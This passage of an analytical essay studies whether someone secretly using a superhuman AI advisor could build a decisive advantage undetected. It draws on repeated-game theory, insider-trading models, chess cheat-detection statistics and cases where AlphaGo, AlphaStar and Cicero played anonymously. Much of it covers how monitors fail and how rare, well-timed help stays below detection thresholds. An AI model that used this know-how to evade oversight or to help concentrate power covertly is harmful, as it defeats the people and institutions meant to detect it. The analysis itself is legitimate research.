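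An owner may be able to use separate holdings together without merging them. Twenty shareholders with 3% of a company each can outvote everyone else while keeping their shares in separate accounts, and twenty newspapers can support the same candidate. Many countries require shareholders who act together to declare their combined stake, so coordinating the votes would be risky, but nobody expects newspapers to declare that they agree. This kind of influence could make an owner very powerful, but it is less clear that it could make a lead decisive, because safety from attack by every rival eventually requires forces or technology under a single command.

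The owner could also bring the channels together openly by giving an innocent reason. In Nautilus' extract from the story, an international group of companies founds a charity called the Humanitarian Alliance, supposedly to coordinate their community projects. Almost all the Omegas' firms support it publicly, many people are grateful for their cooperation, and the alliance ends up governing the planet. The story assumes that no tax office or intelligence agency asks why so many extraordinarily successful firms chose the same charity. That is hard to believe, since the alliance's budget comes to exceed those of all governments combined.

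Finally, a rival may find the links too late. If the owner needs three months from the first revealing transfer to the point where nobody can respond, and investigators need a year to trace ownership through several countries, the owner will finish first. Building factories or buying large companies would take much longer and give the investigators more time. A frightened state might also act after linking only three firms, long before it had traced the whole network. Bringing the gains back together is therefore more dangerous for an owner whose last steps are slow, expensive and physical than for one whose last step is quick and cheap.

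The owner also needs people to run the firms. If three people at each of the twenty firms know about the advisor, the secret has about a 5% chance of lasting ten years at the leak rate assumed earlier. The owner can hide the advisor from the managers, but a manager may still know who gives the firm its instructions and be able to tell a rival.

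## Using secret knowledge against a rival who watches and adapts

So far the rival has mainly had to decide whether to raise an alarm, but most rivals also respond to the owner's ordinary moves. A competitor who sees a mining company keep buying land in one valley may start bidding there too, without suspecting that an advisor chose the valley. Each time the owner acts on the advisor's knowledge, the competitor can learn some of it, which makes it less valuable to the owner.

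The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how far a player should use a secret under these conditions. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, traces their theory to reports they wrote in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their model, two players play the same game many times. Before the first round, chance selects one of several *states*, which are possible facts about the game. The owner of the secret learns the state, while the rival knows only how likely each state is. After every round both see each other's moves, but the rival need not see the score. The games are *zero-sum*, meaning the rival loses whatever the owner gains.

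### Two warehouses and two roads

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) illustrates the theory with small payoff tables, one of which fits a raider who visits one of two warehouses every night while a guard can watch only one. The valuable goods are always in the north warehouse (state A) or always in the south (state B), with equal probability, and the raider knows which. He scores 1 if he enters the warehouse with the goods while the guard is at the other. The guard sees where he goes but not what he takes.

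| | State A, guard in south | State A, guard in north | State B, guard in south | State B, guard in north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raider goes north | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raider goes south | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the raider goes straight to the goods, he has an even chance of scoring on the first night, because the guard doesn't know which warehouse to watch. After that the guard knows where the goods are, and the raider never scores again. If the raider instead ignores what he knows and picks a warehouse at random every night, he scores 1/4 a night on average, whatever the guard does, so by the third night his average total is higher than if he had gone straight to the goods.

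Aumann and Maschler write u(p) for the average payoff that the informed player can guarantee while ignoring the secret, when the rival gives state A a probability of p. The raider does best by going north with probability 1 − p. He then scores with probability (1 − p) × p if the guard is in the south, and p × (1 − p) if the guard is in the north. So u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is 1/2.

A raider who didn't know where the goods were would earn the same 1/4. Aumann and Maschler proved that no mixture of hiding and using the secret does better in the long run, so in a long enough contest the secret adds almost nothing per night.

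The result is completely different if each 1 in the table becomes −1. The table can then describe a driver who takes one of two roads every night while a robber waits on one of them. Only one road has a good place for an ambush. The driver knows which, and loses 1 if he takes that road while the robber is there. Now u(p) = −p(1 − p), so at p = 1/2 he would lose 1/4 a night if he ignored his knowledge, but he loses nothing if he always takes the safe road. The robber soon works out which road is dangerous but can't benefit, because the driver never uses it.

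Whether an owner should hide a fact therefore depends on what the rival could do with it. Competitors who learn where an advisor has found the richest ore can bid for the same land, but they gain little from learning that it warned against a bad merger. A company that avoided every bad merger might still lead people to suspect it had an advisor, and the driver's game includes no penalty for raising that suspicion.

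### Giving away part of a secret

In another of Renault's games, the owner does best by revealing some of what he knows. He chooses Top or Bottom, and the rival chooses among three replies. The two states are again equally likely, and the table shows what the owner earns.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 4 | 0 | 2 with Top, −2 with Bottom |
| State B | 0 | 4 | −2 with Top, 2 with Bottom |

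If the owner reveals the state, the rival plays Middle in state A and Left in state B, and the owner earns nothing. If the owner hides it completely, the rival always plays Right, and the owner's gains and losses average out to zero.

But the owner can earn 1 a round by choosing a row once and repeating it. He chooses Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. A rival who sees Top then puts the probability of A at 3/4. The rival would lose 3 on average by playing Left, and 1 by playing Middle or Right. Middle loses because the rival isn't sure enough of the state, and Right now loses because the owner's row matches the state more often than not. Repeating the row reveals nothing more about the state. The drawback is that the owner has a 1/4 chance of being stuck with the wrong row.

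Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the average that the owner can earn per round in the long run in all three games. This average is the height, at the rival's starting probability, of a string stretched tightly over the top of the curve u(p) from p = 0 to p = 1. The string traces *cav u*, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u.

For the raider, u is an arch, so the string lies along it and hiding the secret is best. For the driver, u is zero at both ends and dips between them, so the string runs straight across and he can reveal everything. In the game with three replies, u has peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, and the string runs from one peak to the other.

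The owner can always reach the string, because he can split the rival's belief into any set of beliefs that average to the original one. He does this by choosing his first move with different probabilities in different states, as with the 3/4 and 1/4 above. Then he plays as if he knew only what the rival now believes.

The owner can't stay above the string because the rival's belief eventually settles. After that, the owner's moves hardly depend on the state, so he earns at most about u at that belief. The possible final beliefs must average to the starting one, since nobody can rationally expect to change their mind in a particular direction. The average of u over those final beliefs is therefore never higher than the string at the starting belief.

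In this argument, the rival calculates its beliefs from the owner's strategy, which a real rival wouldn't know. But Renault also describes a defence, published by Kohlberg in 1975, that works without that knowledge. In the warehouse game, the guard counts how often the raider has visited each warehouse while it was unwatched. If one of the two counts rises above a quarter of all nights, he watches that warehouse. If both do, he chooses between them at random, with probabilities proportional to how far each count is above a quarter. The raider's long-run average then can't exceed 1/4, wherever the goods are, even if the guard never suspects that the raider knows something.

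### Short contests and long ones

In a contest with a limited number of rounds, the player who knows the secret can guarantee a higher average payoff than in an endless one, though that average never rises as the contest gets longer. With two equally likely states, the extra gain per round over n rounds is at most M/√n, where M is the largest absolute payoff in the table.

The owner's extra gain is limited by how far the rival's belief can move. When the owner's move depends on the state, the belief shifts, and the extra gain in that round is at most 2M times the expected shift. The belief starts at p = 1/2 and must stay between 0 and 1. Because nobody can predict the direction of a shift, the expected sum of the squared shifts is at most p(1 − p), or 1/4. That allows one shift of 0.5, about a hundred shifts of 0.05 (5 in total), or about ten thousand of 0.005 (50 in total). Smaller shifts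 therefore let the owner use the secret more in total but less in each round. Over n rounds, the total extra gain can grow only as √n, as it did when the rival just counted wins.

A game devised by Zamir shows that the extra gain can fade this slowly. In state A, the owner's top row pays 3 or −1, depending on the rival's move. In state B, it pays 2 or −2. The bottom row pays the same amounts with the signs reversed. If the owner ignores the secret, he earns nothing on average. If he reveals it at once, he earns 1/2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. But if he favours the better row only slightly in each round, he can earn an average of about 0.4/√n per round over n rounds. That is a total of roughly 4 over 100 rounds and 40 over 10,000.

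The secret's owner also benefits from knowing when the contest will end. The raider can ignore his secret until the last night and then go straight to the goods. If every night is equally valuable, his expected total over n nights is (n − 1)/4 + 1/2, only 1/4 more than if he never used the secret. If the last night's goods are worth as much as those of 1,000 ordinary nights, the gain is 250. For an owner who wants a decisive strategic advantage, the final step may likewise be worth far more than the earlier ones.

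A secret with more possible states lasts longer, though not in proportion to the number of states. Neyman proved that with d possible states the extra gain per round is at most M√(2 log d / n). Going from two states to about a million raises that limit only about 4.5 times. A million states are equivalent to about twenty yes-or-no secrets, and Neyman also showed that the owner can come within a constant factor of the limit by using such secrets one after another. With twenty independent copies of Zamir's game, the owner could spend 500 of 10,000 rounds on each and earn about 180 in total, compared with 40 from one copy.

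Sandomirskiy (2012), in *Repeated games of incomplete information with large sets of states*, found that the extra gain can fade even more slowly when there are infinitely many states and the unlikely ones together have enough probability. His examples also give the players infinitely many moves to choose from, and with finitely many moves the 1/√n rule still holds.

### When the secret changes

The raider has to hide what he knows because the goods never move. Renault describes a version in which they can move between nights and only the raider learns where they are. If they stay put with probability 1/2, the guard learns nothing about tonight from last night's visit, so the raider can go straight to the goods every night and score 1/2 on average. If they stay with probability 2/3, his best long-run average is 0.4. Renault leaves the case of 0.9 as an open question.

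An advisor that keeps finding new facts resembles this version more than the original. A company that knows of one rich deposit has to worry that any bid it makes nearby will reveal it. If its advisor finds an unrelated deposit each year, last year's bid won't help competitors find this year's deposit.

However, the fact that the company has an advisor is a secret that doesn't change. A competitor who guessed it could bid wherever the company bid. The company would keep its advantage only if competitors learned of its bids too late to copy them.

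### Hiding among other people's orders

The guard always sees exactly where the raider goes, but on a stock exchange, an owner's orders arrive mixed with everyone else's. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a single auction in which an insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at what they expect the share to be worth, given that total.

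Let D be the standard deviation of the share's value in dollars, and N the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order in shares. The insider does best by buying N/D shares for each dollar the true value exceeds the expected value. The market makers raise the price by D/(2N) dollars for each share in the total order. The insider's average profit is ND/2.

For example, suppose the market expects a share to be worth $100, D is $10 and N is 1,000 shares. An insider who knows it is worth $110 buys 1,000 shares. His order pushes the price to $105 on average, so he expects to make $5,000. If the noise traders' orders were twice as large, he would buy 2,000 shares at the same average price and expect to make $10,000.

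In this model, half of the insider's information reaches the price, meaning that the market makers' uncertainty about the stock's value, measured as variance, falls by half. This fraction doesn't depend on the amount of noise. When Kyle lets trading continue through a whole day, the insider spreads out his orders, and all of his information is in the price by the end.

Kyle's market makers know that they are dealing with an insider. They can't stop him from profiting because they can't tell his orders from the rest, but they break even, and his profit comes from the noise traders. An advisor's owner could therefore make money in a busy market even if everyone assumed that someone there had an advisor. The lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* make the same point about widely held, frequently traded shares, but add "at least, prior to apprehension". Unlike Kyle's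 market makers, real regulators can ask brokers who placed an order.

An owner can also benefit outside financial markets when a rival can't see his moves clearly. According to Renault, the extra gain may fade only as 1/n^(1/3) if the rival gets imperfect signals of the owner's moves. After 1,000 rounds that factor is 0.1, compared with about 0.03 when the rival sees every move. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) considers an owner who faces a new rival in each round. Aumann and Maschler's result still holds if the newcomers can see all past moves perfectly, but otherwise the owner can sometimes earn strictly more than he would against a single rival who stayed.

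### How an advisor differs from a secret fact

The guard in the warehouse game never learns what the raider takes, but real rivals often see who has won. If the guard checked the shelves every morning, the raider could score only once before the guard knew where the goods were. The raider's long-run average would fall from 1/4 to zero, even if he chose warehouses at random. The original game therefore overstates the long-run gain for an owner whose wins are public.

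The theorem is also too strict in assuming that both players know every possible move and its payoff in each state, so the owner's only advantage is knowing a fact the rival doesn't. An advisor also supplies better reasoning. It may find a move that the rival had never considered and so couldn't plan for. Seeing that move doesn't necessarily help the rival find the next one. A chess player who learns that the opponent is using a computer will probably still lose. The theorem is most useful for lasting facts, such as where a deposit lies or which part of a competitor's product will fail. It probably underestimates what an owner can gain from reasoning that is hard to copy.

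Rivalry isn't always zero-sum, so an owner may gain by sharing what the advisor finds. A steelmaker with a cheaper process could license it to competitors. Renault reports a theorem by Shalev about two-player games in which the uninformed player's payoffs don't depend on the secret. In these games, any payoffs possible in an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, are also possible in an equilibrium where the informed player reveals everything. But the steelmaker might publish the process and still hide the advisor that invented it, because a rival could confiscate the advisor.

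The model also assumes that the rival starts with the correct probabilities and that the owner knows what they are. Renault mentions a game by Sorin and Zamir in which the owner doesn't know the rival's probabilities, and that game has no single long-run value. The most the owner can guarantee himself is less than the lowest average the rival can be sure of holding him to. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) notes that such a gap can also appear when the players care about something other than their long-run average. An advisor that had to guess how suspicious its rivals were could not simply use the model to find the best amount to reveal.

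Even a rival who has never thought of an advisor can respond to what they see, as the German Navy did when it changed its cipher without concluding that the British had broken Enigma. A guard who notices a raider returning to the north warehouse will probably watch that warehouse more closely, whatever he thinks the reason is. A rival's ignorance therefore does much more to protect the advisor from confiscation than to preserve the value of the facts it has found.

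## What happened when strong AI played or wrote among people

The examples of the fund, the twenty firms and the guarded warehouses used invented figures, but in chess researchers can measure what secret advice is worth, because chess programs play far better than any person and people often use them to cheat. Keren (2026) reports in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* that the website Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for fair-play violations. A player who secretly gets moves from a program is in much the same position as an advisor's owner. The program suggests a move, the player makes it, and the opponent sees only the move and the result.

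### One good move a game

Chess cheats often ask for help with only a few moves, because detection systems look for many excellent moves that are hard to find. Keren measured how much this limited help is worth. Two copies of the program Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500 (somewhat past the beginner stage), played each other. A full-strength copy with a rating of 3190, stronger than the world champion, could replace a fixed number of White's moves. White got 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, and Keren averaged each result over a million games.

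Without help, White scored 0.515, slightly more than half because White moves first. Replacing one move at random made no difference, and replacing five raised the score only to 0.585. But one well-chosen replacement raised it to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822.

The helper decided when to step in by estimating how much it would add to White's final score by acting now and how much it could expect to add by waiting. It stepped in once waiting no longer looked better. A cruder rule, which stepped in as soon as the helper's move beat White's by a fixed margin, got only 0.656 from one move.

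Either way, the helper has to watch the entire game. An owner who consulted the advisor only when he felt unsure would probably choose worse moments and gain much less. To let the advisor choose the moments, he would have to keep sending it confidential information, which would require more staff or equipment that could give him away.

People would also gain less than the engines did, because they are worse at winning from a good position. In positions at move 30 where White could expect to score 0.75, the engines scored 0.81 on average, but human players with similar ratings scored 0.64. Keren therefore suggests subtracting about 0.08 from the engines' scores, which gives a human cheat a score of about 0.63 with one assisted move. An owner loses some of the benefit in the same way when the advisor makes one brilliant decision and ordinary staff make the rest.

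### What a count of good moves misses

The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a cheating-detection system by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (described in Turk and Polson's *Chess Signatures of Play*, 2026). For each position, the system estimates the probability that an honest player of a given strength would play the move a strong chess program ranks first. It adds up these probabilities, compares the sum with the number of top-ranked moves the player made, and measures the difference in standard errors. The system flags a difference of around 4 standard errors.

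Suppose two players each find the best move in 20 of the same 40 positions. One finds it in the easy positions and misses it in the hard ones, as people usually do, and the other does the reverse. Regan's system gives both the same score because it adds up the whole game, although the second player looks much more like a cheat.

Turk and Polson prove that a statistic can't detect whether a player's best moves came in the hardest positions if it depends only on how hard the positions were and on the overall collection of good and bad moves. They also simulated honest games with about the accuracy of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, and then reassigned the best moves to the hardest positions. Regan's score stayed exactly the same. The altered games couldn't occur in real chess, where a different move leads to a different position, but they show that an average can miss this pattern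 entirely.

Turk and Polson's own test uses the order of events. Imagine plotting a game as a moving point, with the difficulty of the position on one axis and the quality of the move on the other. An honest player's moves get worse as positions get harder and better as they get easier, so the point goes back and forth along roughly the same line. In their model, a cheat reacts to a hard position by consulting a program, and an excellent move follows one turn later. The point then tends to travel in a loop, and the test measures the area that the loop encloses. If cₜ is the difficulty of the position at move t and qₜ is the quality of the move, the area is, apart from small terms at the ends of the game,

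A = ½ Σ qₜ (cₜ₋₁ − cₜ₊₁)

A good move adds most to A when the position is very hard just before it and easy just after it. For honest players in the simulation, A averages about zero, however accurate they are.

The test also has a weakness, because a cheat who takes a little help with every move hardly changes A. Counting good moves catches that cheat easily, so Turk and Polson recommend combining both methods. For either kind of cheat, the combined test scored an assisted game as more suspicious than an honest game at least 93% of the time.

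### Betting against an honest player

A single game is usually weak evidence of whether a player had help. In Turk and Polson's main simulation, even a game played with the heaviest help looked more suspicious than an honest one only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor therefore has to combine evidence from many games, but if it checks after every game, each check is another chance for a false alarm.

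Turk and Polson test for cheating with an imaginary bet. The monitor starts with $1 and bets all its money, game after game, that the player is cheating. A game so odd that only 1% of honest games would look odder multiplies the money by about 4.45. A typical game multiplies it by 0.64. The monitor raises an alarm when it reaches $100.

The payouts are set so that the monitor doesn't make money on average from an honest player. If the monitor stops betting once it reaches $100, and P is the probability that it ever does, its expected final wealth is at least 100P dollars. Since it began with $1 and its bets were at best fair, 100P can't exceed 1, so P is at most 1%. This limit, called *Ville's inequality*, holds however many games the monitor watches and however often it checks. In 400 simulated honest matches of up to 60 games, the alarm never went off.

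The faster the monitor's money grows, the sooner it catches a cheat. The alarm sounds once the money has grown 100-fold. With the heaviest help, the natural logarithm of the money rose by 0.313 a game on average, which predicts an alarm after about 14.7 games (log 100 divided by 0.313). The median in the simulation was 14. With moderate help, the logarithm rose by only 0.029 a game, which predicts an alarm after about 158 games. The monitor caught 46% of those cheats within 60 games.

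Turk and Polson then varied the number of assisted moves in each 40-move game. The table shows how often the monitor caught the cheat during a 40-game match.

| Assisted moves per game | Detection power |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

More games wouldn't necessarily expose a cheat who takes very little help. The monitor loses about a third of its money after each typical game, so if odd games are too rare, its money shrinks towards zero however long the match lasts. A rival who knew exactly how the cheat's games differed from honest ones could choose better bets. If the rival multiplied its money by the likelihood ratio after each game, the logarithm of that money would grow on average by the KL divergence per game, which is positive whenever there is any difference. But few rivals would know that much about a hidden advisor, and a general-purpose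 monitor might never detect faint help.

These results come only from simulated players, and the simulated cheats leave exactly the pattern that the test detects. A real player who concentrates harder when the position becomes difficult might respond with good moves and look like a cheat. The monitor also needs a record of honest play for comparison. Turk and Polson used 800 honest games, and they warn that an honest player who has improved since those games could look suspicious.

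### Ordinary moves and extraordinary results

Keren's best strategy needs only two assisted moves a game, fewer than Turk and Polson's monitor could detect. This comparison is rough, because one study used chess engines and the other used random numbers to stand for moves, but it suggests that the moves could pass as honest. The player's results would be harder to explain. The next table treats each game as a win or a loss and shows when the player's total would on average be 4 standard errors above the 0.515 that White scores without help.

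| Help per game | Average score | Equivalent rating advantage | Games to reach 4 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move, engines | 0.705 | about 150 points | 111 |
| Two moves, engines | 0.822 | about 265 points | 43 |
| One move, people (estimated) | 0.625 | about 90 points | 331 |
| Two moves, people (estimated) | 0.742 | about 185 points | 78 |

The rating advantage is how much stronger than the opponents an honest player would have to be to get the same score. Keren estimated the human score only for one move, and the figure for two moves subtracts the same 0.08.

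The calculation assumes that the opponents remain equally weak. A chess website would gradually pair the winner with stronger ones, until the winner's higher rating made the results look ordinary again. As with the firms, this would protect a newcomer better than an established player. A rival might still notice that a player with the results of a strong club member made mostly weak moves. Regan's system can estimate a rating from move quality alone, so comparing that estimate with the player's results could reveal help that neither would reveal separately. Neither study tested this comparison.

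The player could also accept help in fewer games. If the engine in the table had two assisted moves in one game out of ten, it would need about 4,200 games to reach 4 standard errors. By then it would have gained about 130 points from the help, compared with 13 if it had used the help in all of its first 43 games. The square-root rule predicts this tenfold increase for a hundred times as many games. The gain would be worth even more if the player saved the help for the games with the largest prizes.

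A strong result can also make a rival suspect an honest player. In November 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik suggested that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had been too successful in scoring 45.5 points from 46 fast online games. Turk and Polson call this the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which confuses the chance that an honest player would get such a result with the chance that a player who got it is honest. Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. A separate analysis co-written by Polson put the probability that Nakamura was honest at about 99.6%.

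### When stronger play looks more human

Keren's cheat plays like a weak player for most of the game and like a champion once or twice. An advisor could instead improve every move slightly, staying close to what a person would do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried this in several games in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They wanted programs that people could understand and cooperate with, and were not trying to hide anything.

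The researchers started with *imitation models*, neural networks trained to predict a human player's next move. They then had a program simulate 50 continuations before each move, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation model. This penalty is closely related to the one behind the exponential formula for choosing plans. A large penalty made the program copy the imitation model, while a small one let it play whatever move looked best.

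With a moderate penalty, the program played better and predicted human moves more accurately. In chess, the imitation model for players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of those players' moves by itself and 54.3% when it also looked ahead. In Go, looking ahead raised accuracy on professional players' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs that looked ahead also won more than 85% of their games against the imitation models. When Jacob and colleagues reduced the penalty much further, accuracy fell below that of the imitation model alone in both games.

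The imitation models could become both stronger and more humanlike because they played worse than the people they imitated. The chess model for 1900-rated players was hundreds of rating points weaker than they were. It had learned which moves people make but didn't plan ahead as people do, so it made mistakes that a person would have avoided. Having the model look a few moves ahead corrected some of them. Jacob and colleagues found that this improved predictions most for strong players, who presumably plan furthest ahead.

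This is consistent with the earlier result that a better plan always leaves some evidence. That result concerns an advisor's distance from real human behaviour, whereas Jacob and colleagues began with an imperfect copy of that behaviour and made it more accurate. Once a program plays as well as people do, it can't improve further without departing from how they play. So an owner shouldn't expect this method to provide a superhuman advantage without leaving evidence. Rivals should also be careful about using a plain imitation model as a monitor's baseline, because it would underestimate good human planners and the monitor might accuse some of them.

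The results were different in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players form alliances and fight over a map of Europe. Jacob and colleagues used a version without written messages. With the penalty at one setting, their program predicted human moves as well as the imitation model did and scored about 1.4 times as much. With a smaller penalty, it predicted human moves less accurately than the imitation model but more accurately than a program with no penalty, and it scored slightly higher than that program. Playing like a person may help in Diplomacy because success depends on what the other players expect. An owner who needs human partners might likewise prefer human-looking plans even with nothing to hide.

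Jacob and colleagues measured how well their programs predicted moves, but they didn't ask anyone to tell the programs from people. Other developers had already tested this in effect, by letting strong programs play against people without saying which player was the machine.

### Master, AlphaStar and Cicero

At the end of December 2016, an unknown player called Master began beating the world's best Go players in fast games on two Asian websites. Quartz gives the final record as 60 wins, no losses, and one tie, which the website recorded when an opponent lost his connection. A person good enough to win three-quarters of such games would win 60 in a row about once in 31 million attempts.

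Rivals recognised superhuman play from the results before they knew who was responsible. Suspicion increased with each win, according to the European Go Federation's *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*. Dou (2017) wrote in *Is AlphaGo the Master?* on 4 January, less than a week after the player appeared, that nearly everyone agreed it was an AI. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that many thought a team other than DeepMind might have built it, since scientists in China and South Korea were working on similar programs. Hassabis announced, also on 4 January, that it was a new version of AlphaGo.

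In July 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar began playing StarCraft II, a fast war game, on the public European servers. Blizzard, the game's maker, announced in advance that AlphaStar would play anonymously against people who had agreed to take part. These players therefore knew they might face an AI, and some of them tried to identify it.

They soon suspected three accounts, whose names were unreadable strings of capital I's and small L's. *Where's AlphaStar?* (Gong, 2019) reports that two of the accounts had won 53 of their 60 games and the third had won 52. Recordings of the games showed none of the shortcuts people use to command groups of units. One user suggested that AlphaStar sent its commands through a software interface that didn't record them, but Gong notes that nobody knew whether the missing shortcuts were a reliable sign. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players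 at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players also noticed that all three accounts had played the same number of games over a similar period, and that some of their actions would have been extremely difficult for a human. The accounts were AlphaStar's, and DeepMind responded with several measures to keep the trial blind, including changing accounts regularly.

The win rates alone would have been weak evidence, because a strong person who opens a new account also wins most games at first. The matching schedules were more useful. They were unrelated to how well AlphaStar played, but they linked three accounts that might otherwise have looked like separate players. Rivals could link a hidden owner's firms in a similar way, for example by noticing that two of them always file their financial accounts on the same day. The missing shortcuts are less relevant to an advisor, because a person carrying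 out its plans would use the ordinary controls.

AlphaStar was also much weaker than Master relative to the best human players, and players identified it even though it wasn't superhuman. It ranked in the top 0.5% of European players at about the time they identified it. The final version reached the top 0.15% and won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents, but it couldn't beat the world's best player.

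Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, attracted much less suspicion. It negotiated in writing, so it had to persuade people as well as choose moves. Between August and October 2022 it played 40 games anonymously in an online league and sent more than 5,000 messages. Meta states that it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its opponents mostly assumed it was human, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*. Experts judged that about 10% of its messages didn't fit its own plan or the state of the game, but Diplomacy players lie to each other, so an inconsistent message isn't evidence that the sender is a machine.

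One in ten participants did as well as Cicero, so its success did not stand out. The owner of a superhuman advisor might escape notice in the same way by settling for a place among the top tenth of investors or negotiators, but that is far from a decisive strategic advantage.

The three programs differed in strength, but their opponents also differed in how much reason they had to expect a machine. Go players had watched AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine months before Master appeared, and StarCraft players had received an announcement. Cicero's opponents had far less reason to expect a machine that could negotiate, because ChatGPT hadn't been released yet. A program that played exactly like Cicero would probably meet more suspicion today.

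### Decisions and the reasons for them

A single decision is usually weak evidence of who made it. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had an early-2023 version of ChatGPT make decisions in five simple games that economists use to study fairness, trust and cooperation. They showed 647 people pairs of decisions, one by ChatGPT and one by a human, and paid them for correctly identifying which was which.

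In four of the games, the judges did no better than guessing. They did slightly better in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. ChatGPT always cooperated in that game, while some human players didn't. In a game where two players try to name the same planet without communicating, the judges were right less than half the time.

The judges did much better when they could also read a short written reason for each decision, and beat chance in every game except the one about planets. ChatGPT had been told to act like a person and write informally, but its reasons were still more technical than human ones and often mentioned expected payoffs. So once a rival can ask for reasons, it does matter whether a decision can be explained, and not just whether it is ordinary. But an owner could explain the decision in his own words, and newer models can probably imitate everyday explanations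 much better.

Dvorak and colleagues also studied what people do when they know an AI is deciding for their partner. In a game where one player could trust another with money, 73% trusted a human but only 62% trusted the AI. Across all five games, knowing an AI was involved reduced expected payoffs by about 6%, even though a real person still received the partner's share. An owner whose use of AI was discovered could therefore lose some cooperation long before anyone considered confiscation.

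When participants couldn't tell whether their partner was using the AI, they behaved much as they did towards a human, even though they expected many people to use it. Their general awareness of AI did not make them more guarded towards a particular partner. However, the stakes in that experiment were tiny, and a government that suspected a foreign rival of having an AI advisor would have much more reason to be careful.

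Longer conversations contain more evidence that a participant is a machine, though the other participants may not notice it. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) put students and AI agents using GPT-4 and Llama 2 into anonymous groups of six to debate which diet best combines nutrition with concern for the climate. Each player tried to persuade the others in private text chats, and the students learned only at the end that some players were machines.

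Flamino and colleagues concluded that the agents could blend in but were unpersuasive. Students changed their minds after 4 of 134 completed conversations with an agent, compared with 32 of 250 (about 13%) in the groups without agents. The agents changed their minds after about a third of their conversations with students. Nobody could have recognised an agent from one change of mind, but the pattern was clear to researchers who had all the conversations and knew which players were agents.

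These agents had no advantage to hide, and both experiments used models that are now several generations old. A persuasive agent would leave a different pattern, because unusually many people would agree with it. A rival could look for that pattern by counting how often people changed their minds, just as a chess website counts wins, if it knew which conversations involved the same agent.

### From games to strategy

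A monitor in chess can use hundreds of millions of human games as a baseline, and a program can judge every move in seconds. Rivals in other fields seldom have either advantage. Nobody has millions of comparable corporate takeovers or peace negotiations, and experts may disagree for years about whether a particular decision was good. Turk and Polson suggest using their method on trading desks, where decisions are frequent and recorded. It would help little in judging a company's decision to enter a new country.

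The results of strategic decisions also come too slowly for most of the tests in this section. A chess player can finish 43 games in a weekend, but a company that made two major acquisitions a year would need more than twenty years to make 43, and its staff, its competitors and the economy would all have changed by then. So the detection rates from chess probably overstate what rivals could learn by watching a firm or a state.

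However, the opponents in these games could examine little beyond moves, messages and public records. They couldn't search DeepMind's offices or question its engineers. Most also had little at stake, and the people who found AlphaStar did so out of curiosity. Spies and regulators can investigate an AI's owner in other ways that don't depend on how many decisions the owner has made.

The gain from help will probably also differ outside chess. Keren tested only weak players, who make many large mistakes for a helper to correct. Able managers may make fewer obvious mistakes, but business and politics are much harder to calculate than chess and may leave more room for improvement.

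Keren's most transferable finding is that rare help can be very valuable if it comes at the right moment. An owner who relied on the advisor for a single acquisition or treaty would leave too little data for a statistical monitor, as in the earlier case of a few large contests. A rival would then have to judge that one decision on its merits. Chess websites can do this because they have programs at least as strong as the ones the cheats use, but a rival without its own advisor has no comparable way to check an acquisition or treaty.

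## Whether rivals' own AI would close the gap

A rival with strong AI of its own could use it to judge an acquisition or a treaty, roughly as a chess website judges moves. That would help it *detect* the advisor's influence. It could also use the AI to get equally good advice (*matching*), or to make itself harder to beat, rob or attack (*hardening*). Detection only makes sense if the rival suspects there is something to find, but matching and hardening make sense even for a rival who has never heard of the advisor's owner.

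### What a weaker observer can miss

Cryptographers have precise definitions of what it means for two sources of data, P and Q, to look alike. Let D be a test that either flags a sample or doesn't, and let

advantage of D = |Pr(D flags a sample from P) − Pr(D flags a sample from Q)|

P and Q are *statistically indistinguishable* if this advantage is negligible for every possible test. The largest advantage any test can have is the total variation distance, so the earlier limits on detection were statistical. P and Q are *computationally indistinguishable* if the advantage is negligible for every test that someone could run with a realistic amount of computing, even if a test that needs more computing could tell them apart.

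A program can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million random-looking bits. It can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so someone who tried every key could tell its output from coin tosses almost without error. No computer could try that many keys, and if the program is good, nobody knows a shortcut.

An advisor's plans might be hidden from rivals in the computational sense. A weak AI would see only a routine purchase of a shipping firm, while a stronger one would work out why the timing was so good. But this protection is much less reliable than a cipher. Ciphers rely on problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, whereas the advisor's owner relies on rivals having worse AI, which may change within a year. Rivals can also keep records of the owner's decisions and re-examine them with each new model. The plans therefore have to look ordinary to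 future AI too, for as long as discovery would hurt the owner.

Even a superhuman advisor can't hide how many contests a firm has won. A clerk with a calculator can check whether the total exceeds 5,155 out of 10,000 even contests, the alarm level in the earlier example. The square-root limit on hidden wins therefore applies even when the observer is weak. The observer must still add up the right results and know what to compare them with, and AI could help with both.

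### Linking firms and estimating the baseline

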